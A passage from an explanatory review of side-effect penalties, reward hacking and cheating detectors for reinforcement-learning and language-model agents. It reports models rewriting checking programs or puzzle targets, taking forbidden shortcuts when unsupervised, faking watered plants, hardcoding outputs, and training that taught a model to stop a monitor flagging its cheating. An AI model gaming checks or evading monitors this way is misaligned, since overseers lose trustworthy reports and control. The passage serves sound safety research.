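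A version of the removal task contained "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random. With λ = 0.5, damage to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The new cells counted as deviations from the starting state, so the agents learned to destroy them, just as the other agent had taken the sushi.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a wider search for a good λ in SafeLife. For building patterns, every agent in the search got a worse combined score for reward, speed and safety than an agent that did nothing. For removing cells, no setting gave both good performance and few side effects. Small penalties made little difference, and when λ was above about 0.35, performance fell first and side effects fell only after the agent had stopped attempting the task.

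AUP did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, where Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used just one extra goal, generated without any knowledge of the task. They let an agent wander at random, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number as the reward for the extra goal. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

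| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Penalising any change from the starting state protected green cells better than AUP did in the three still worlds, but the agent earned less reward there, and it usually earned none where there were spawners. Turner and colleagues suspect that the AUP penalty sometimes helped the agent learn, which would explain the cases where reward went up.

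These are good results for a method whose penalty does not refer to green cells, but the agents still caused between a quarter and three quarters of the original damage. Turner and colleagues also scored the agents on their training levels. In a separate test with a new level every episode, side effects tended to be higher, though still lower than without AUP. Four or eight extra goals worked worse than one, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. λ also had to be set carefully, because at high values the agent stopped moving.

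*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also accepts any scoring function in place of the learned estimates. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but still has to choose the scores and decide what counts as a violation.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

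A side-effect penalty keeps the written reward and subtracts from it when the agent causes disruption. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) questioned the reward itself in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but hardly any evidence of what they want in others.

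In one example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The robot then encounters lava and, if it takes the reward literally, drives straight into it.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares on a route. Alice's written weights are w̃, and M̃ is the world she had in mind. The robot considers many candidates w for the true weights and works out how likely each one is:

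P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- P(w) is how plausible the candidate was to begin with.
- φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that the written reward leads to in Alice's world, so w·φ̃ is how good those routes would be if w were the true reward.
- β reflects how skilled the designer is. A high β means that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in her world.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that a candidate gains nothing by making every route look good.

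Alice's world has grass, and her reward keeps the robot off it, so a true reward that gives points for grass becomes unlikely. Her world has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. If weights of −10, 0 and +10 per lava square were equally plausible at first, they remain so.

The robot's route depends on how it handles this uncertainty. Suppose it earns 10 points at the target and loses 1 per step. A 4-step route crosses two squares of lava, and an 8-step route avoids them. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score values the routes at 6 and 2 and drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot maximise its score under the worst candidate, which gives −10 per lava square. The short route is then worth 6 − 20 = −14 and the long route is still worth 2, so the robot goes round.

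The tests used random maps in which 5 percent of the squares were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 noisy numbers per square. When Alice's reward was based directly on those numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava far better than one that followed the reward literally. Both robots did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because its candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw numbers and could not exactly match a reward based on the classifier's labels.

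The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids anything new, good or bad. It would go round an unfamiliar pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be more useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which develops the method further, also describes policies that favour actions whose reward varies little between the candidates.

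The designer must still supply a list of candidates that includes something close to the true reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums. The designer must also choose a reference point for worst-case planning, because where each candidate's zero is set affects which one gives the lowest score. If staying put scores zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot will stay put.

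The method also relies on the written reward being right for the world the designer had in mind. Suppose the delivery robot's test building had fire alarms, and the designer never noticed that setting them off would earn a high score. Inverse reward design would assume that the designer foresaw the best-scoring behaviour and approved of it. The robot would then take the missing penalty as mild evidence that false alarms are fine. If the test building had no alarms, the robot would be wary of them.

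### Learning the missing penalties from people

People who watch an agent can often see a harm that its designer missed. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) had agents learn a penalty from observers' feedback after deployment. Their main example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way.

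The robot collects feedback on some actions in some states and trains a model to predict the penalty for the rest. This resembles intrinsic fear, except that people can point out harms that no accident signal records. The robot then plans again, giving priority to the task. It may fall short of its best possible task performance by up to a fixed amount, called the slack, and within that limit it minimises the predicted penalty.

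If the fastest route takes 20 steps across the rug and the best clean route takes 23, a slack of 3 steps, or 15 percent, lets the robot avoid the rug. Where a clean route existed, the slack needed was typically within 15 percent of the cost of the task. But with the same slack, the robot would still dirty the rug if the best clean route took 200 steps. Dirtying a rug to avoid such a long detour is reasonable, but injuring a person would be unacceptable, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to harms that are undesirable but not dangerous.

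They compared several kinds of feedback in simulation:

- Correcting the robot whenever it did something wrong taught it the most per example, but somebody had to watch constantly.
- Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions worked well after about 500 answers. A strict reviewer, who rejected every harmful action, taught the robot nothing about which harms were worse. A lenient one taught it nothing about mild harms.
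- Demonstrating the task was easier for people but less reliable, because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrations never visited.

All of these depended on what the robot could perceive. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from its inputs, people's objections to pushing the box seemed inconsistent, and the robot could no longer learn to avoid the rug. Designers tend to leave out this kind of detail because it is irrelevant to the task.

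They also suggest changing the room instead of the robot. If a person rolls up the rug, the robot needs no new penalty. This works even when every route crosses the rug.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

Feedback after deployment usually comes after some damage. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), from DeepMind, describes ReQueST, a method for getting feedback beforehand. A person judges a range of computer-generated behaviours before the agent acts in the real world.

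ReQueST starts with a model of how the world responds to actions, trained on random movements or safe demonstrations. It uses this to generate four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there is most informative.
- Behaviour that the reward model scores very highly, which may reveal reward hacking.
- Behaviour that it scores very low, which adds examples of danger.
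- Behaviour unlike anything so far.

A person gives each step a reward, the reward model learns from these labels, and the cycle repeats. The second kind is especially relevant when the list of penalties is incomplete, because it searches for the policy that would score highest under the current reward and shows it to a person before any agent carries it out.

In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap it had never met. Agents trained with older methods crashed in roughly 70 to 90 percent of trials. With enough questions, agents trained with ReQueST did not crash and reached the goal in most trials. ReQueST also earned much more reward than the other methods in a car-racing game. A program stood in for the person in both tests, so the tests don't show how well people would notice harm in an imagined sequence.

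ReQueST doesn't require anyone to list dangers in advance, but its model of the world has to include them. It could show the delivery robot's designer a false fire alarm only if the model predicted that pulling the alarm handle empties the corridors. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that such models are hard to get for complicated visual worlds.

### Listing what is permitted

A list of permitted behaviour has the opposite default, since it forbids anything the designer forgot. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a version that applies to the state of the world rather than the agent's actions. As Saisubramanian and colleagues explain, the agent first looks for a plan that leaves every feature it is unsure about unchanged. If no such plan exists, it asks a person which features it may alter. In a later version, the agent stops work if it can't avoid side effects.

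If something is missing from this list, the agent leaves some work undone or asks an extra question instead of causing damage. That is usually better, but the designer has to describe the world in terms of features that can be locked, and a person has to answer the questions, which soon becomes annoying if the agent needs permission for every door and chair.

Permitted lists are now widely accepted as sensible for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two systems that check these calls from outside the model. Progent gives each call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse, an idea that clearly draws on the work on reachability.

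However, an agent can do harm with a tool it is allowed to use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made an unauthorised change, such as writing to the wrong person or editing the wrong item. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent, so checking only for success would have missed these cases. The rate was 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4 percent on the rest.

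A list that permits "send email" allows all the misdirected emails. A list of permitted recipients would stop many of them, but somebody would have to write one for each task. The agent could also ask when an instruction is unclear, but this is hard to teach by penalising mistakes. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant.

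### Language models in the old gridworlds

A penalty for side effects can also make language-model agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of harmful results among favours designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the share of requested favours that agents did also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the agents that had asked for help succeeded less often by the same amount. Telling agents about the errors their changes had caused seemed to help them find safer ways to do a favour without refusing it. The penalty applied to harming one specified team, so the experiment tested a penalty for a listed harm rather than a general measure like AUP.

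The box-pushing world comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small worlds that DeepMind released in 2017. Some have one reward that the agent can see and a hidden one that also counts safety. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the worlds to text and gave them to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, were well behind the best available by late 2026.

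| World | What goes wrong | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | The agent moves a box somewhere it can't be recovered from | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Absent supervisor | The agent takes a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato watering | The agent makes dry plants look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

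The gap between the two scores shows that some of the reward came from unsafe behaviour, but a model may break the rules simply because it hasn't been told them or its goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat race where stepping back and forth over one arrow earns points without finishing a lap. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a possible 45 or so. A second model scored 48 without being told, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem.

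A good hidden score could also be an accident. In another environment, where the agent has to accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it wrongly treated the square that switches it off as an object to collect and moved straight onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no such gap between them. In the boat race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over an arrow, earning about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest model earned about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward, though its training stopped early for lack of money.

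They tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding randomness, but none of these changes to the training worked. The models understood the grid well enough to find the shortcut almost at once, and then never tried the safe route.

The same lack of exploration could make a side-effect penalty ineffective, though Çağatan and Zhao did not test one. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts. If all four attempts take the shortcut and lose the same number of points for it, subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty, and training does not steer the model away from the shortcut. The penalty starts to work only when at least one attempt does not take the shortcut.

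## Penalties updated during training and detectors for a whole class of cheating

Another approach is to keep a list of harms and add to it while the agent trains, whereas side-effect penalties try to avoid needing a list. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues released Dynalize, a system of this kind for tasks such as counselling and story writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

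### A list that grows during training

The main reward in Dynalize comes from a reward model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer the first at

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of half a point therefore means a 62 percent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.

At each training step, the model being trained writes 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 prompts. Dynalize adds penalties as follows:

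1. Every five steps, it picks 32 answers at random from the previous step, two each from 16 of the prompts.
2. A large language model, the proposer, reads these answers, their reward scores and the current list of penalties. Labels show which answers scored above the average for their prompt. The proposer concentrates on faults in those answers, because they are the ones that training reinforces.
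3. The proposer describes any new fault in a sentence or two, so that a judge can check for it in a single answer. It needs evidence of the fault from at least two prompts. A further check rejects faults already on the list, and at most one new penalty joins it each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every answer at every step against the whole list.
5. When no sampled answer triggers a penalty any more, Dynalize drops it.

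The reward for answer y to prompt x at step t is then

r_t(x,y) = r_RM(x,y) − λ Σ hⱼ(x,y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and the sum runs over the penalties currently on the list. hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds fault j in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. This is the ordinary penalised reward with a list that changes. For example, an answer that scores 2.0 but has three listed faults receives 0.5, so it now ranks below a faultless answer that scores 1.2.

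### Results in counselling and story writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. In the counselling task, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model reflected clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other task, it wrote short stories, and the reward model reflected people's preferences between stories.

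Benchmarks that played no part in training measured real quality. The counselling benchmark, MindEval, has one language model play a patient for ten turns and another grade the conversation from 1 to 6. The writing benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, gives a score from 0 to 100. In the table, "late training" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Training reward | Counselling: best | Counselling: late training | Stories: best | Stories: late training |
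|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising after the benchmark scores had started to fall. Dynalize ended with lower scores from the reward model but higher scores on both benchmarks.

Stopping early would have achieved part of this. The ordinary counselling run scored 3.69 at its best point, two thirds of the way from 3.39 to 3.84. But finding that point requires an independent measure of quality, and Dynalize still did better. Dynalize's scores also fell, from 3.92 to 3.80 and from 62.1 to 60.5 by the last step, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

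About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural language free of templates and repeated phrases. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. Dynalize therefore did much more to remove irritating habits than to improve the substance of the advice. The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize, but the gaps were at least as large when two other models graded the same conversations.

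### How the faults spread

When Baldo and colleagues used the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. This was probably the penalty for conversational filler, added at step 47, which gives "Okay, so" as an example. The five penalties added earlier had not slowed the rise. In the writing task, nearly all stories from the ordinary run ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

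By the end of the counselling runs, replies from models trained on the reward model alone had more than four of the discovered faults on average, compared with fewer than two for models trained with Dynalize. The most common faults never fully disappeared. Rarer ones vanished within a few steps of being penalised, and Dynalize then dropped their penalties. Dynalize may have to restore a dropped penalty. In the writing run, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

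Five of the 20 counselling penalties are for variations on the same fault: explaining the science behind a suggestion when the patient hasn't asked. They were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The model may have moved from one form of lecturing to the next, much as the plans that Liu and colleagues collected in SocioHack changed to fit the wording of each patch. Another possibility is that the check for duplicates missed the overlap. An answer could then have received several penalties for a single lecture, which would make λ larger for this fault than for others.

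### Correcting the reward model instead

A designer could also use a list of discovered faults to repair the reward model itself, so that it stops rewarding them. Baldo and colleagues tried this with a counselling model. They took replies that had no listed faults and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and paired each with a faulty reply to the same prompt. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the reward model's roughly 30,000 training examples, retrained it, and then trained the counselling model again.

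As before, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the new reward model, Dynalize found 15 faults, most of them different from the original 20. One was ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night." Most of the original faults had involved padding, so the corrective pairs may have made the reward model favour short replies too much. A few old faults also came back, including asking several questions at once.

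The retrained reward model matched people's preferences on 78.6 percent of test pairs, compared with 78.5 percent for the original. From this figure alone, a designer could not have known that one set of faults had largely replaced another. The experiment covered only one round of retraining. Further rounds might help, but each would require training the model again to find out what it now exploits.

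### Faults that are rare or have not appeared yet

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can penalise a fault only after the model has started producing it. Unlike the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues, Dynalize can't give a warning before training begins. The delay does little harm for a habit like opening with "Okay", because later training steps can correct the habit before anyone uses the model.

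The delay matters more for a fault that is rare but serious. Suppose a fault appears in 1 percent of answers, spread evenly over the prompts. The chance that a sample of 32 answers includes the fault on two different prompts is about 4 percent at each check, or about 80 percent over the 40 checks in a run. If the fault appears in one answer in 1,000, the chance over the whole run is only about 2 percent, even if the proposer recognises every example in its samples. A counsellor that gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies would probably finish training without a penalty for it.

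### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* describes a method that can be used before anyone has noticed a fault. At each training step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A model might learn to satisfy a criterion like "well organised" by opening every answer with a list. With dropout, this trick earns that credit only at the steps that include the criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

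The models trained on medical and scientific questions, and a stronger judge that played no part in training graded them on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. Dropping 60 percent made the medical score slightly lower than dropping none.

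With half the criteria dropped, scores still declined after their peak, but more slowly. On science, they fell 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run. One reason they still fell may be that rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria are similar and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns some reward. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and this version did better on both subjects.

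Dropout leaves any gaps in the rubric unfilled, whereas the method in *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

### One check for every route

A penalty worked much better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, March 2026), because all the known ways to cheat had something in common. In the paper, language models solve an arithmetic puzzle set up as a small programming task. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file holds the program that checks the answer. The model sends back both files and receives a reward of 1 if the check passes.

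A model can therefore earn the reward without solving the puzzle, by rewriting the checking program or by changing the puzzle's numbers or target. The researchers can easily calculate the true reward by testing the answer against the original puzzle.

Most of the models Khalifa and colleagues tried did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written and that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. This was enough to change the result of reinforcement learning, after which one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles.

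They used this model to test penalties. Its reward became

- 1 for passing the check with a correct answer,
- 1 − p for passing the check by cheating,
- 0 for failing the check.

All three values tested, p = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, kept cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. The model's real performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. Instructions in the prompt not to tamper with the check reduced cheating faster but also damaged real performance. With the stricter wording, the share of puzzles solved correctly fell to zero.

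A model still gets some reward for cheating under this formula. Suppose it can solve 60 percent of puzzles honestly, so that it averages 0.6 if it never cheats. If it cheats whenever it is stuck, it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − p), which is 0.9 at p = 0.25 and 0.7 at p = 0.75. A larger penalty reduces the gain from cheating but removes it only at p = 1, where the reward equals the true reward. This may partly explain why the larger penalties did better.

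The penalty also reduced cheating on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of cheats among programs that passed the visible tests. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, this share was 0.38 for the model trained without a penalty and fell to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On a harder set of problems from LeetCode, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The cheating there took other forms, such as writing the expected outputs into the program, so the penalty also reduced cheating it had not targeted. The rate on HumanEval still remained above the 0.03 measured before any of this training.

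Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning examples worked even better. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles, the best result of any method tested. Finding the cheats requires checking every example for correctness, but only once.

### Why the penalty covered what nobody had listed

When the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model cheated, it almost always rewrote the checking program, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning always changed the puzzle's target. A designer who had watched only the first model might have penalised changes to the checking program and missed changes to the target. In the experiments that closed two of three loopholes partway through training, cheating moved to the third.

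Khalifa and colleagues point out that, in their environment, passing the check with a wrong answer requires tampering with a file. A program that compares the returned files with the originals can therefore catch every such case, including tampering that nobody has thought of. In their experiments, they used the true reward to identify cheating, so they tested the penalty with a perfect detector. But a simple file comparison should work just as well in this environment.

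The penalty in this environment covers every way of cheating, so the designer only has to make it large enough. If it had covered only a list of individual tricks, the result would have depended on whether the model found one that wasn't on the list.

When a designer can describe cheating this precisely, preventing it may be simpler than penalising it. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checking program in a file the model can't change. The puzzle's numbers and target could go there too. A penalty is more useful when the model needs to be able to change that file for legitimate work.

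### Why such a class is seldom easy to define

The file comparison works because an honest solution needs to change only the blank for the answer. But in ordinary software work, a programmer often has to correct a faulty test or update one after changing what a program does. Penalising every edit to a test would discourage this work, and exempting legitimate edits would require someone to judge which edits are legitimate.

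Cheating is hard to detect even on HumanEval. A model that writes the expected outputs into its program has edited only the part it was supposed to edit, so comparing files can't catch it. Failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating, because a genuine attempt may contain a mistake that the visible tests don't reveal. Khalifa and colleagues had to use a language model to distinguish cheating from such mistakes, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. Their environment also omits many settings in which models cheat, including web browsing and large software projects.

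The boundary is even harder to draw in counselling. Opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when the model does it nearly every time. A judge that sees a single reply can enforce a rule against "Okay", but it can't detect that some other phrase has become a habit. A rule against "formulaic language" would cover more, but it would depend on what the judge counts as formulaic, and the model could learn to exploit that too.

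### Learning to recognise cheating from inside the model

A detector may be able to learn a class of cheating from examples even if nobody can define that class exactly. It could check the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but earlier work cited by Khalifa and colleagues found that penalising visible signs of cheating there can remove the signs without stopping the cheating. Two methods from 2026 use the model's internal workings instead.

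Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied cases where a model takes a shortcut but its reasoning looks sound. In their maths task, each question contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so a model could copy the number and write plausible working around it.

For each answer, they calculated the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. They compressed each gradient into a short list of numbers, called a "fingerprint", and sorted the answers into two groups by the similarity of their fingerprints. A reviewer then inspected the 16 most typical answers in each group and decided which group was cheating. In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model that was not told what the loophole was.

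A detector's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. On programming problems, fingerprints had an F1 score of around 80 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the best earlier method and 10 percent for a language model that read the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues used the fingerprints to filter training data, not as a penalty. They stopped reinforcement learning before cheating had taken over, had the model answer the training questions again, discarded the answers that looked like cheating, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly. For maths and programming, the answer also had to pass a check that it didn't depend on the planted hint.

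| Training | Maths | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on randomly chosen correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

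Stopping early accounts for most of the rise from 5.7 to 37.1 in maths. Choosing answers by fingerprint instead of at random added about 5 points in maths and logic and 7 in programming, a useful gain that did not require anyone to describe the loophole in advance.

However, the reviewer has to recognise cheating in the typical examples, and the two groups have to correspond to cheating and honest work rather than to some other difference. Detection in maths became less accurate once more than 90 percent of answers involved cheating, because the sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size. Like Dynalize, the method can detect cheating only after it has appeared.

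### A detector prepared in advance

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, removed that last requirement. They started with a 20-billion-parameter model that rarely cheated on programming problems. A different language model wrote three kinds of examples: solutions that exploited a weakness in the tests, honest solutions written after considering such an exploit, and honest solutions written without considering one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these texts through the original model, recorded its internal activity, and trained a small network to detect from that activity where cheating occurred.

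They then applied the unchanged detector to a later version of the model, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Among 553 of its answers, the detector flagged every one that cheated and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those 14, a language model that labelled the text had also found passages related to cheating. For instance, in one answer the tested model settled on a cheat, but the answer ended before it produced any code.

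Next, they repeated the reinforcement learning with the detector in the reward. Flagged passages lost reward, and heavily flagged answers also lost the reward for passing the tests. Cheating stayed near zero in three runs of 720 steps, twice the original length of training. These models also solved more problems honestly than models trained without the detector. A simpler detector did about equally well, so preparing examples in advance probably mattered more than the choice of network.

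A detector's reliability also depends on how training uses it. In a variant, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model directly to lower the detector's score, and by step 720 the detector no longer flagged known examples of cheating. With the reward penalty, it still flagged nearly all of them. *hacktrace* (2026) describes the general problem as a feedback loop, in which training on a detector's output changes the behaviour that the detector has to recognise. A designer who trains on a detector's output needs to keep testing the detector on known examples.

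The detector generalised well from another model's text to the trained model's own answers, and from an early version of the model to a later one. But the prepared examples covered the same three test weaknesses that the model later exploited. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had anticipated the kinds of cheating, though not the particular answers, so their results don't show whether the detector would have caught a fourth kind.
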